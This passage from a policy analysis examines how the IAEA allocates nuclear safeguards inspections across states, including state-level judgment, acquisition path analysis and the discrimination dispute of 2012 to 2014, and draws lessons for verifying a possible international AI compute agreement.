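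Canada's share doubled as inspectors went from spending 458 days there in 2014 to 837 in 2018, although the number of facilities stayed at 34 and Canada had the broader conclusion throughout. The most likely explanation is that Canada was moving more spent fuel into storage, which inspectors have to verify. Across all states under integrated safeguards, inspector-days at separate storage sites rose from 453 to 748 over the same period. When total field time in these states fell slightly in 2019, the IAEA attributed the drop partly to fewer transfers of material. If this explanation is right, the IAEA nearly doubled its inspection of a trusted country because the country was moving more fuel, much as it would have under the old criteria.

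The cost figures need more caution than the inspector-days, because the IAEA was still revising its cost model in 2014 and 2015 and warned that some changes from year to year might come from the revisions. Neither measure shows what the inspections achieved. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, criticized the implementation reports for adding financial information while giving less on whether inspections met their goals.

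Inspection effort in 2018 was also not proportional to the amount of nuclear material. States under integrated safeguards held about 97% of the material covered by comprehensive agreements but received 73% of the inspector-days spent under those agreements. Per significant quantity, the other states received about twelve times as many inspector-days. That ratio exaggerates the difference in treatment, because most of the material in the first group is plutonium in spent fuel, which inspectors can check quickly in large amounts. The ratio also depends heavily on Iran, which accounted for 989 of the 1,581 inspector-days in the other states.

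### Iran

Iran had 18 facilities in 2015, or 2.5% of the world total, and got more than a quarter of all inspector-days. That comes to about 120 days per facility, compared with 12 in Japan and five in Germany. Enrichment plants, which take a lot of inspection anywhere, explain only part of the difference. In 2018, the three enrichment plants in states that had an Additional Protocol but not yet the broader conclusion got 201 inspector-days each. All three were almost certainly Iranian. That was three times the average for enrichment plants under integrated safeguards.

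The IAEA had reason to inspect Iran more closely. In 2014 it concluded that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful use, but could not conclude that all of Iran's nuclear material did. The number of inspectors also depended on what Iran had agreed to. Iran accepted extra monitoring under an interim deal in 2013, and more under the nuclear deal of July 2015, which limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The extra work included monitoring stored centrifuge parts, which contain no nuclear material and would ordinarily be outside the IAEA's remit.

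The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the IAEA expected to need about $10 million a year in additional funding for 15 years for its work on the Iran nuclear deal (GAO 2016). The IAEA also planned to move 18 experienced inspectors to Iran from its other divisions, about one in thirteen of the inspectors it had at the end of 2015, and to hire and train more. Its members had kept its budget from growing faster than inflation for most of the previous thirty years (Findlay 2016, *What Price Nuclear Governance?*), so it had little spare capacity elsewhere. At first, voluntary contributions from governments paid for all the work on the deal.

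These contributions make the table above somewhat misleading. Adding the voluntary money that the IAEA spent on the two deals makes Iran more expensive than Japan in all four years, although only narrowly in 2014. In 2018 the totals were €22.1 million for Iran and €18.6 million for Japan. (The IAEA does not divide the rest of its voluntary spending by country, so Japan's true total may be a little higher.)

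Comparing countries by days is harder. Iran's inspector-days fell from 2,170 in 2015 to 989 in 2018, but the IAEA reports in a note that it spent 1,187 calendar-days, which include travel and rest, on the nuclear deal in 2018. The main table lists 1,867 calendar-days for Iran and about 2,850 for Japan, and it is unclear from the note whether Iran's figure already includes the 1,187. If it does not, Iran's total was 3,054, still the most of any country.

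By the mid-2010s, the IAEA was concentrating on the country that worried many governments most, as its critics had wanted. But governments had largely arranged this themselves, through a special agreement with special funding, so it is weaker evidence that an inspectorate will shift its ordinary resources based on its own judgment.

Iran also shows how quickly an inspectorate can lose access. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. Some returned in August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor, and others later visited undamaged sites. But by November 2025, inspectors had not been back to the bombed enrichment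 plants and could not verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

Any sensible assessment of Iran in late 2025 would have justified more inspector-days than before, but the IAEA could use hardly any of them. North Korea is a more extreme case. In 2019 the IAEA spent about €1.5 million on staying ready to return there and carried out no inspections. In 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement over a suspected secret reactor, yet during the civil war Syria received only two inspector-days in 2015 and none in 2018. State-level judgment can direct inspectors to the states that most need inspection, but inspectors are often least able to work in those states. An AI agreement would therefore need some way to respond when a state refuses inspection, other than assigning it more inspectors.

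### Does the criticism hold up?

The criticism amounts to the following argument:

1. Japan and Germany are very unlikely to divert nuclear material to weapons.
2. The IAEA spends a large share of its inspection effort on them.
3. The same effort would do more to detect cheating in less trusted states.
4. Therefore, the IAEA should move inspectors from Japan and Germany to those states.

Few people would dispute that Japan and Germany are unlikely to build a bomb, but how much a state is inspected should also depend on how much material it could divert. At the end of 2018, states under integrated safeguards held 1,157 significant quantities of separated plutonium, and the other states with comprehensive agreements reported essentially none. One percent of that plutonium would be enough for about eleven bombs. A large flow of material also makes a diversion easier to hide. If a plant processes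 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, up to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go missing within the margin of error. At a small plant with equally good instruments, the margin of error would cover much less plutonium.

The low probability may also depend on the inspections. Other governments trust Japan partly because inspectors have counted its plutonium for decades. If the IAEA stopped counting, a future Japanese government that wanted a weapon would find the declared stock a much more attractive source. This is a good reason to keep some inspectors, but a poor reason to keep all of them.

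The leaked reports support the critics' claim about the share of inspection effort for Japan, but much less so for Germany. Together, the two countries received about a quarter of all inspector-days in 2014, 2015 and 2018. A claim that they received much more in earlier decades would need figures from those decades.

The claim that inspectors would achieve more elsewhere is the most doubtful. Halving the effort in Japan and Germany in 2018 would have freed about 860 inspector-days, nearly enough to double the number in Iran. But inspector-days mostly go to declared plants, and Iraq showed that a state determined to cheat can do the important work at undeclared sites. Searching for hidden sites usually requires complementary access under the Additional Protocol. In 2018 the Protocol was not in force in 46 states with comprehensive agreements, so extra inspectors could not have used complementary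 access there.

A more modest version of the criticism still holds despite this objection. Complementary access worldwide took 329.5 calendar-days in 2018, only 2.4% of the IAEA's time in the field. The IAEA could have doubled it with about an eighth of the field time it spent in Japan, and left inspection there largely intact. Inspectors would still need some idea of where to go, and much of that comes from analysts reading declarations, trade records and satellite images, so some of the money saved might be better spent on analysts than on more visits. But it is hard to believe that the last eighth of the time in Japan did more good than doubling the search for undeclared activities everywhere else would have done.

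Inspecting trusted states also reassures other states, which has little to do with catching violators. The 1945 joint declaration on atomic energy by the United States, Britain and Canada, quoted in the introduction to safeguards by Harvard's Belfer Center, called for inspection "to protect complying states against the hazards of violations and evasions". A state that keeps the rules benefits from knowing that its neighbours do too. Because inspectors check Japan's plutonium, China and South Korea do not have to rely on Japan's word about it, and Japan benefits if they feel less need to prepare for a Japanese bomb.

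The reassurance argument supports a solid minimum of inspection in every state with a large capability, but it does not show that effort above the minimum should keep rising in proportion to the size of that capability. Nobody has measured whether 1,375 inspector-days in Japan reassure its neighbours more than 1,200 would. The neighbours may care more about whether inspectors can reach every important plant, and whether the inspectors would report a problem, than about the exact number of days.

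In an AI agreement, the criticism would have less force at first, because the United States and China don't trust each other the way the IAEA's critics trusted Japan. Each would want inspectors in the other's data centres even if every neutral expert thought both countries were complying. The criticism would apply better to a country that hosts large data centres and that both of them trust, if there turns out to be one.

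## How the IAEA judges a state as a whole

The ceilings in INFCIRC/153 leave the IAEA a lot of discretion, some of which it has always been free to use to treat states differently. Paragraph 81 lists the criteria for deciding how many routine inspections a plant actually gets, how long they last and when they happen. Several are technical, such as the form of the nuclear material, the kinds of plant the state has, and how much material it exchanges with other countries. The list also includes the quality of the state's own accounting: whether plant operators are independent of the officials who check their books, how promptly the state sends its reports, whether the reports agree with what inspectors find, and how much material the state cannot account for.

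Two states with identical plutonium plants, each with a ceiling of 900 inspector-days, could therefore get different amounts of inspection. One that reports promptly and accurately might get 400 days, while one whose reports arrive late and don't match the inspectors' measurements might get 700. However, paragraph 81 gives no weights, so nobody can calculate from it how many days a late report should add. It also applies to one declared plant at a time. A state like Iraq before 1991, with orderly accounts and a large secret programme, would do well on most of these criteria.

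### How the state-level concept developed

The IAEA finished its first evaluation of a whole state in 1995. In 2001, Australia became the first country with an inspection plan designed for the state as a whole, and the IAEA's board accepted a general framework for such plans the following year. These early plans still started from the uniform criteria the IAEA applied to each type of plant, and planners then reduced inspections where they knew enough about the rest of the state.

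Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* traces the phrase "state-level concept" to the IAEA's safeguards report for 2004. The phrase refers to the general idea of planning and evaluating inspections for each state as a whole, while a "state-level approach" is the plan for one particular state. The IAEA also called its safeguards "information-driven" for a while, but dropped that phrase because some people took it to mean that unverified information would influence the conclusions.

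According to Bytchkov and Cooley in *IAEA Safeguards System*, until 2010 the IAEA wrote state-level approaches only for states with the broader conclusion, its finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. That year it set out to write them for every state, and to plan from objectives instead of a checklist. For example, instead of requiring inspectors to count the spent fuel at a reactor four times a year, the IAEA might set an objective of detecting the removal of spent fuel within a certain time and let planners choose between visits, cameras and seals.

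Some member states were unhappy with the concept and with how the IAEA had explained it, and in 2012 they asked for a report. The IAEA gave its board one in August 2013, which led to more questions. After six technical meetings and 17 meetings with individual governments, it produced a much longer explanation, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The IAEA still bases its work on these two papers.

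In 2014, 53 states had a state-level approach. By the end of 2019, 132 of the 183 states with safeguards agreements had one. According to Bytchkov and Cooley, the 132 included 67 of the 69 states with the broader conclusion, which were the states the IAEA trusted most. Most of the others had a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. None of the ten states with larger nuclear programmes and no Additional Protocol had a state-level approach, and these were the larger programmes where the IAEA had the least access.

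The IAEA has since revised the method. By June 2025 it had written or updated approaches for 45 states under the new procedure, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). All 45 had the broader conclusion, and the IAEA was still adapting the procedure for other states.

### Finding the paths to a weapon

The IAEA starts with the same three objectives for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It tries to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material, undeclared production or processing of material at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the state. The equivalents for AI would be chips that disappear from a declared data centre, a forbidden training run inside one, and a hidden data centre.

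These objectives are too general to tell inspectors where to go, so the next step is acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the technically plausible ways in which the state could obtain material for a weapon, and break each one into steps. The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared plant for converting uranium and a declared research reactor. The state could:

1. take uranium from the conversion plant;
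2. make it into targets for the reactor at a secret workshop;
3. irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium;
4. extract the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant.

Two of these steps happen at declared sites and two at hidden ones. Each step gets its own technical objective, such as detecting the secret manufacture of targets. The analysis ends once the state has suitable material, and does not cover turning it into a bomb.

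Bytchkov and Cooley report that a path counts as plausible if the state could use it to get one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. The revised procedure sorts paths by whether they would take up to two years, between two and five years, or five years or more, so a path is no longer left out just because it is slow.

The result depends heavily on how long analysts think each step would take. Under the original method, the team assigned to each country had to judge how quickly that country could develop a technology it lacked, and two teams might judge similar countries differently. To make the estimates more consistent, the IAEA defined a standard model of a secret plant with help from experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including the United States and Russia. The model has fixed processing times and a list of the equipment, industry and knowledge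 a state would need to build and run the plant. Analysts now compare each state with the same list.

The uniform criteria assumed that any state might already be able to turn diverted material into a form suitable for a weapon, including at secret plants. This was cautious, but it meant that the IAEA inspected a country with no relevant industry as if it might have a secret reprocessing plant. Under path analysis, the IAEA instead tries to find out what each state could do.

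An AI inspectorate could list paths to a forbidden training run in much the same way. One path might be to smuggle in chips, install them in a disguised building, connect enough power and start training. Another might be to switch a declared cluster from permitted work to the forbidden run. That switch could take only days, so almost every state with a large training cluster would have a very short path. Analysts would also have to update the list often, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a run needs, which might make a path practical that was too slow or too conspicuous a year earlier.

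### From ranked objectives to a yearly plan

The IAEA cannot watch every step equally closely, so it ranks the technical objectives. It gives more attention to shorter paths and to paths that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or the plants that make them. It also ranks an objective higher if the objective covers a step that many paths share, or if inspectors can check it effectively. For example, every path that extracts plutonium from irradiated fuel includes reprocessing, so good evidence that a state has no secret reprocessing plant helps inspectors assess all of those paths.

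A simple calculation shows why planners do not need to watch every step closely. If the checks on a path are independent and the chance of detecting step i is pᵢ, the chance of detecting at least one of n steps is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The uniform criteria used three detection probabilities: 20%, 50% and 90%. With a 20% chance of detection at each of the four steps in the research reactor example, inspectors would have a 59% chance of catching the state at one or more of them. Raising the chance to 90% at just one step would bring the overall chance to about 95%. Inspectors would naturally choose the step that took the least effort to watch.

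But these numbers are mostly guesswork for the hidden steps. Inspectors can calculate the chance of noticing a missing fuel assembly from the number of assemblies they check, but they can't do the same for a secret workshop at an unknown address. So in 2014 the IAEA expressed its goals as probabilities only for declared plants, and described the effort needed against undeclared activities in more general terms. It now sets performance targets for hidden steps too, and tries to meet them with complementary access and analysis at headquarters.

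The ranking also helps explain why Japan still gets so many inspectors. Its separated plutonium gives it a very short path to a weapon, whatever its government intends.

Next, the team writes the state-level approach, an internal document that matches each technical objective with ways of meeting it. The document lists more than one way where possible, so that planners can compare costs. For instance, they can use accounts and inspections to detect the removal of spent fuel from a reactor. They might use published research and, where the Additional Protocol is in force, complementary access to detect secret processing elsewhere in the state. One visit can serve several objectives, and inspectors can combine visits to plants that are close together. Senior managers and a committee review the document before the head of the safeguards department approves it. The IAEA discusses relevant parts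 with the state, particularly anything that affects visits, but does not share the whole document.

The team then turns the approach into an annual implementation plan, which lists the year's inspections and other work. The team can change the plan during the year, for example to send inspectors back to a plant if a sample from it contains particles that do not fit the state's declaration.

### Evaluating the state

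For every state with a safeguards agreement, a state evaluation group brings together what the state has declared, what inspectors have found, and information from outside sources. The outside information includes satellite images, scientific papers and anything other governments choose to share. The same group does the path analysis and writes the state-level approach.

When the IAEA evaluates a state as a whole, it mainly looks for inconsistencies in the information it has. A satellite picture might show a building that is missing from the state's site map, or a scientist might publish an experiment that used nuclear material not listed in the state's inventory. The IAEA then asks the state to explain. The explanation is often innocent, such as a clerical error, but the IAEA says these evaluations have in a number of cases uncovered material and activities that states should have declared.

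In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Because there is so much information to analyse, a lot of the work of judging a state happens at desks in Vienna.

Once a year, the group writes up its findings and an internal committee reviews them. The head of the IAEA then reports a conclusion about each state to the board. To reach a favourable conclusion, the IAEA must have done enough checking, followed up the anomalies it found, and seen no sign of a safeguards concern. It can draw the broader conclusion only for a state with an Additional Protocol. For other states, it can conclude at most that declared material remained in peaceful use.

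### The six state-specific factors

The IAEA adjusts its plans to the state at several points in this process. It says it uses six factors for this and no others. The table sorts them by the kind of fact they concern.

| Factor | Kind of fact | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn | Legal status | Whether the state has an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion |
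| Nuclear industry and related technical capabilities | Capability | Reactors, stocks of material, research on enrichment |
| Technical capabilities of the state's accounting system | Capability | Whether national officials carry out their own inspections and have their own instruments |
| Ability of the IAEA to use certain measures in the state | Practical access | Remote cameras, unannounced inspections |
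| Nature and scope of cooperation | Conduct | Prompt reports, visas for inspectors, answers to questions |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Conduct and practical access | Unresolved anomalies, delayed samples, power cuts, local security |

The categories overlap a little. The broader conclusion is a legal status because it allows a different set of inspections, but a state gets it partly through years of satisfactory conduct. The last factor covers very different things, from unresolved anomalies, which may be a reason for suspicion, to power cuts that stop a camera, which are usually only a practical problem.

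In the formula for state-level judgment, g(C, R, T), capability corresponds to C, and conduct makes up most of R, the compliance record. Several rows cover transparency, T, because it depends on whether the state has an Additional Protocol, which measures it permits and how readily it lets inspectors in.

The six factors do not include a government's intentions. The IAEA says that they exclude political considerations, and that path analysis involves no judgment about whether a state intends to follow any of the paths. The IAEA is therefore not supposed to send more inspectors to a country because it is a dictatorship, has a hostile neighbour or is on bad terms with the United States. A president's speech in favour of building a bomb would not fit any of the six factors either, although it would probably lead analysts to read the state's next declaration more carefully.

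Intentions may still enter the judgment indirectly. If a state repeatedly refuses access to the same building, the refusals count as poor cooperation, and most people would also take them as evidence of what the state is planning. But the IAEA can cite the refusals without making claims about the state's plans.

Analysts first use a state's technical capabilities to decide which paths to a weapon are plausible and which deserve priority. Cooperation and past experience matter later, and mainly affect how often inspectors visit and what they do there. A state that often files reports late may therefore get more visits, but analysts do not add a path that its industry could not support because of that record, or remove a path because a state cooperates perfectly.

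In most of the IAEA's examples, good conduct reduces inspection. A state that consistently reports on time makes visits easier to plan, and may get fewer of them. If a state's operators can attach the IAEA's electronic seals to shipments themselves, inspectors may not need to be there. Governments probably find it easier to accept fewer inspections for cooperating than more inspections for not cooperating. But when the number of inspectors is fixed, the two have much the same effect, because a state that doesn't get the reduction receives a larger share of the inspectors' time.

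Practical constraints can also lead to more inspections in a state that has done nothing wrong. If a plant's internet connection is too unreliable for remote cameras, the IAEA may have to send inspectors instead. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem with a country whose data centres could not support automated monitoring, and it would need to explain that the extra visits were not an accusation.

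### The broader conclusion and integrated safeguards

Of the six factors, the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about a state most clearly affects how often inspectors visit. To get the broader conclusion, a state needs a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA must then find no sign that declared material has gone to weapons or that the state has undeclared material or activities. Mayhew reports that reaching the first broader conclusion usually takes four to ten years. Afterwards, the IAEA must decide each year whether the conclusion still holds.

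The number of states with the broader conclusion rose from 69 for 2019 to 75 for 2024, the first year for which the IAEA drew it for Morocco. The number was again 75 for 2025, and the IAEA was still evaluating another 63 states with both agreements, according to a statement by the EU (2026) to the IAEA's board.

A state with the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, which reduce how often inspectors check spent reactor fuel, for example. The fuel contains plutonium, but nobody can use it in a weapon without extracting it at a reprocessing plant. Under the uniform criteria, the IAEA allowed that a state might already have a secret plant, so inspectors checked the fuel every three months. If the IAEA has good grounds to believe that there is no secret plant, it can assume that a state that stole the fuel would still have to build one. Inspectors would then have more time to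 notice the theft, so they can check once a year instead.

The IAEA has in effect replaced three counts of the fuel with a continuing search of the rest of the country. The saving is sound only if that search gives good reason to believe there is no secret plant.

States can also lose the broader conclusion. The IAEA could not draw it for Libya for 2019, the only such case when Mayhew was writing in late 2020. Ukraine has since lost it as well. The EU said the IAEA again did not draw it for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. The IAEA found nothing there that suggested a move towards weapons. Losing the broader conclusion therefore does not necessarily reflect badly on a state's conduct, since it may only mean that inspectors could not get to the material.

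Libya disclosed a secret nuclear programme in 2003, yet by 2014 it was one of the 53 states under integrated safeguards. The serious violation did not permanently disqualify it, and about ten years of access and verification were enough to bring its inspections into line with those of Canada or Germany.

The argument for relaxing inspection of spent fuel does not carry over well to AI. That argument depends on there being a slow and difficult step between stealing the fuel and having usable plutonium. The operator of a declared training cluster faces no such step and could start a forbidden run immediately, whether or not the country also had a hidden data centre. An inspectorate that was confident there were no hidden clusters would still need to check the declared ones just as often.

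The argument works better for chips that are not ready for training. If the cables in a data centre are too slow for a large training run, the operator would have to buy and install new ones first. If that took three months, inspectors could visit every couple of months instead of every week, but only if they were confident that the state had no suitable equipment in storage.

### How many inspector-days this saves

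In 2014 the IAEA said that it aimed to make inspection more efficient within each state and did not intend to shift effort from one group of states to another. It has been careful not to promise that state-level judgment will let inspectors spend much less time in trusted states and so free them for work elsewhere. Its aim is narrower than the one its critics had in mind when they complained about Japan and Germany.

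It did claim savings, and cited budget figures as support. The 53 states under integrated safeguards had 75% of the nuclear material under safeguards but used only about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states without an Additional Protocol had 2% of the material and used more than 20% of the budget. These figures are weak evidence of a saving because they do not show what the IAEA spent on the same states before. Spent fuel in the first group and Iran in the second also distort the comparison, as they do in the 2018 figures.

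A regression study published in 2024 used the IAEA's yearly totals from 1980 to 2022 to estimate how much inspection effort integrated safeguards save. In the full model, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer inspector-days a year, a highly statistically significant result. The model controlled for the amount of nuclear material, the number of plants, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, the number of Additional Protocols, the use of remote monitoring, voluntary funding, and the year.

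The estimate is also much too large. In 2022, 69 states were under integrated safeguards, so it implies a saving of about 12,000 inspector-days a year. Leaked IAEA figures for 2018 imply a worldwide total of only about 6,700 inspector-days. If the estimate were right, the IAEA would have needed almost three times as many inspector-days without integrated safeguards. Even measured in calendar-days, the total field effort in 2018 was about 13,700, not much more than the supposed saving.

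The Holy See, Monaco and Palau are all under integrated safeguards, but none of them has a nuclear industry, so the IAEA cannot have saved 176 inspector-days a year in any of them. For 176 to be the average, it would have to have saved thousands of days a year in each of a few states, such as Japan, Canada and Germany.

Other results from the same model suggest that it had great difficulty separating one cause from another. Additional Protocols had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction, so the roughly 140 in force would have added about 20,000 inspector-days or more, which is also impossible. More remote monitoring was associated with more inspector-days, although the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved 277 of them in 2010. With only 43 years of data for eight explanatory variables, most of which rose together, a regression can easily produce a large positive effect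 and a large negative one that roughly cancel out.

As a check, the study also modelled the number of inspections instead of inspector-days. In the full version of that model, integrated safeguards had no statistically significant effect. A smaller version, which left out the amount of material, the number of plants and the number of Additional Protocols, found about ten fewer inspections a year for each additional state under integrated safeguards. However, it explained little of the variation from year to year. The study therefore gives some reason to think that integrated safeguards reduce inspection, but it does not support an estimate of how much.

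Estimates from people who looked at the inspections are far smaller. One, published in a European safeguards bulletin in 2004, put the saving at around 5% of inspector-days overall and about 20% at reactors and plants that make ordinary reactor fuel. Five percent of the 2018 total would be roughly 350 days a year, or about five for each state under integrated safeguards. A later estimate is about the same size, with several hundred inspector-days saved by ending the quarterly checks at the most common type of power reactor.

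These savings are useful for an agency with a tight budget, but they would be too small to support a very different distribution of inspectors. The revised procedure has not changed that distribution much. In almost all of the states where the IAEA has applied the procedure, it expects the average number of field visits each year to stay the same or fall, and in a few it expects a small increase.

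## Objectivity and equal treatment when states are judged

A government that thinks inspectors have singled it out will care about even a small change in the number of visits. When the IAEA followed uniform criteria, such a government could check that it inspected the same kind of plant the same way everywhere. After the IAEA began planning inspections around each state as a whole, some members argued that the new approach was discriminatory, and others complained that they could no longer tell whether it treated states equally.

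### The discrimination argument

The charge of discrimination rests on a short argument:

1. An inspectorate owes the same treatment to all states with the same obligations.
2. State-level judgment gives some of these states different treatment.
3. Therefore, state-level judgment is discriminatory.

The IAEA accepts a version of premise 1, having promised in its 2014 paper on the state-level concept not to discriminate between states with the same type of safeguards agreement. This promise does not address the largest inequality, which is between the types. Most states accept inspection of all their nuclear material, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states offer only certain plants for inspection, and three other states have agreements that cover specified items. Any unfairness here comes from the agreements themselves, so inspectors cannot correct it by planning their visits differently.

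Premise 1 is hard to assess until "the same treatment" is defined. It could mean that every state gets the same number of inspector-days. It could mean that the inspectorate applies the same criteria to every state, even if some states then get more days than others. Or it could mean that inspectors have the same probability of detecting a given violation in every state.

Suppose an AI inspectorate has 24 inspector-days to divide between two states, and each visit takes one inspector one day. State X has one large data centre and admits inspectors unannounced, while State Y has three and requires a week's notice. Each visit to a site hosting a forbidden training run has a 20% chance of exposing it in X but only a 10% chance in Y, where the operator has time to hide it. The table shows the chance of catching a run that lasts all year at one site, assuming that visits are independent and inspectors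 divide their time in Y equally among the three sites.

| Meaning of equal treatment | Visits to X | Visits to Y | Chance of detection in X | Chance of detection in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal days | 12 | 12 | 93% | 34% |
| Equal criteria (six visits per site) | 6 | 18 | 74% | 47% |
| Equal probability of detection (as near as whole visits allow) | 3 | 21 | 49% | 52% |

If both states get the same number of inspection days, a violator would probably escape detection in Y but almost certainly be caught in X. If both get the same probability of detection, Y receives seven times as many visits as X for three times as many sites. Y's government would probably resent this, especially if it had an ordinary reason for wanting advance notice, such as protecting customers' trade secrets.

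Russia's complaint in the nuclear dispute was about criteria. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told an IAEA symposium that the old system was universal because each type of plant faced the same requirements in every state with the same legal obligations, whatever its political system. Nobody asked for equal inspection days in every state, which would require as many inspectors for Monaco as for Japan.

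If "the same treatment" means equal criteria, premise 1 is plausible but premise 2 is doubtful, because an inspectorate that applies one function g(C, R, T) to every state is also using equal criteria. A tax office that audits late filers more often likewise has one rule for everybody. The disagreement is about which differences between states may count. Russia would count only material and plants, but states agreed to more than that in the 1970s. Under paragraph 81 of the template agreement, the IAEA must consider how well a state keeps its accounts, so the uniform criteria were narrower than the agreements required.

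The argument does not show that judging states is discriminatory in itself, but outsiders can't check these judgments the way they can recompute a formula. If two similar states get different amounts of inspection under state-level judgment, an outsider can't tell whether the IAEA saw a relevant difference or simply favoured one state.

Aiming for an equal chance of detection in every state is a reason to judge states individually. Under the uniform criteria, the IAEA aimed for the same chance of detection at similar declared plants, but it has a much better chance of finding a hidden plant where the Additional Protocol is in force. Treating declared plants identically therefore leaves the overall chance of detection unequal across states. The IAEA might try to compensate by inspecting states without the Protocol more heavily, which is what Berdennikov wanted to prevent. The Protocol is voluntary,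 and he asked for a special procedure to protect states that had not joined it from an "endless quest" for undeclared activities. Under his procedure, if such a state's explanation did not satisfy the IAEA, the agency would have to report to its board, which would decide what to do.

He had a point, partly because more visits to declared plants do little to expose hidden ones, as Iraq showed. He did not give this reason, but it means the extra inspection would burden these states without making detection much more equal.

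### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

The state-level concept had appeared in IAEA reports for eight years before governments seriously challenged it at the June 2012 board meeting. Mayhew gives several reasons for the delay. In a 2010 speech, the head of the safeguards department had made the concept sound new, and the board did not receive the first operational details, such as the state-specific factors, until 2012. In 2011, the board had found Syria in breach largely on the basis of American intelligence, and some governments had not realised, or did not like, that the IAEA used such information.

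In *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, Hibbs (2012) reported that Russia's opposition emerged that year in closed meetings. It became public in September. According to Mayhew, the Russian delegation accused the IAEA's staff of making safeguards decisions "behind closed doors" and of following members' resolutions selectively.

Other governments' objections appear in the IAEA (2012) record of a committee drafting that year's safeguards resolution. Brazil wanted to balance the draft's demands on states by stressing the staff's duty to apply safeguards strictly according to each agreement. Iran supported this and added that the IAEA had legal obligations too. Syria and Russia each asked to restore wording from the 2010 resolution. These amendments would have tied the IAEA's staff more closely to the agreements and to earlier decisions, but none rejected the idea of looking at a state as a whole.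 These governments therefore seem to have been at least as worried about who controlled the new system as about how it worked.

Mayhew also lists complaints without naming the governments that made them. Some thought the IAEA would use the concept to gain the powers in the Additional Protocol indirectly. Others believed it had consulted certain members but not them.

The first official explanation, IAEA (2013), cited the board's own 1995 statement that safeguards should verify whether declarations are complete as well as correct. Mayhew calls the reaction to it "vitriolic", and people who attended the board meeting told him that senior officials contradicted one another about whether the state-level concept was the same as integrated safeguards.

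After a year of consultation, the 2014 paper was much better received. In it the IAEA gave several assurances:

- The concept creates no new rights or obligations for the IAEA or for states.
- It is not a way of getting the information and access in the Additional Protocol from states that have not accepted it.
- The IAEA will consult a state before changing how it inspects there.

The paper also limited the state-specific factors and path analysis to technical matters, and it included a promise not to shift effort from one group of states to another. Berdennikov welcomed nearly all of this. He also welcomed a resolution that the IAEA's members adopted by consensus that September, under which a state had to agree to the practical arrangements for inspections on its territory. Without it, he thought, "consultation" could have become a briefing at which officials told the state what they had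 already decided.

The promise not to shift effort between groups of states probably helped diplomatically, but it rules out much of what state-level judgment could achieve. An AI inspectorate that took such a promise literally might be unable to move 200 inspector-days from State A, which is open, to State B, which has missing chips.

Russia had little at stake in inspections of its own plants, because as a nuclear-weapon state it chooses which ones to offer. Its motives may have been partly political, but Carnegie Endowment (2014) thought its questions were good and that the IAEA had to answer them to governments' satisfaction if the state-level concept was to develop further.

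Russia is still not satisfied. Its statement to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, called state-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the IAEA's board has received a comprehensive report and made a decision. By then the IAEA had for years been using them in most of the states it inspects.

### Five objections to the procedure

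Some of Russia's concerns had support on the American side. In 2019 and 2020, Russian and American experts, including Berdennikov, met to look for common ground. According to NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), the organisers were surprised by how much they found. When participants disagreed, the split was often between former IAEA staff of both nationalities and former government officials. They considered the state-level concept valuable but worried that subjective criteria might enter the plans.

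The groups that evaluate different states may not judge alike. In 2014 the IAEA responded to this concern by saying that each group works as a team and follows structured methods, and that a division director, a departmental committee and a separate quality-assurance section then check its report. Reviewers should catch a careless report, but they are less likely to notice that two careful reports treat similar states differently unless somebody reads them side by side. Bytchkov and Cooley, writing as part of the same Russian-American project, asked the IAEA to compare its state-level approaches with one another. They noted that a 2019 IAEA paper had acknowledged concerns about how the groups were working.

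Cooperation is also hard to score. Berdennikov called it subjective, as he did the IAEA's experience in a state, because both depend on the opinion of IAEA staff. He thought the factor for technical capabilities was so vague that it could cover almost anything. Mayhew replied that the IAEA has spelled out what it means by cooperation, and that much of it, such as the date a report arrived, is easy to measure. The IAEA's list of what counts as cooperation includes its own conduct, such as how promptly it tells a state what inspectors found.

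Even when the facts about a state are measured, somebody has to decide how much each one should count, such as whether five late reports are worse than one refused visit. A precise measurement can also be a poor guide to risk. In 2012 the IAEA could not get timely answers from 71 states. Hibbs found that nearly all of the states that were often late were developing countries with very few declared nuclear activities, and he did not conclude that any of them was cheating. If the IAEA scored lateness strictly, it would send inspectors to countries that are short of officials. It does not seem to score lateness that way, since Monaco and Uruguay missed many deadlines that year and both were under integrated safeguards by 2014.

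Poorer countries had a similar worry about the factor that covers a state's accounting system, because they are the least likely to have an advanced one. One state that was about to move to integrated safeguards feared that it would lose the broader conclusion because of weak accounting. Mayhew answers that none of the factors is a minimum requirement, and that the IAEA helps states improve their accounts. He concedes that a state could in theory lose the conclusion if its accounting was weak in a year when the IAEA lacked the resources to make up for it.

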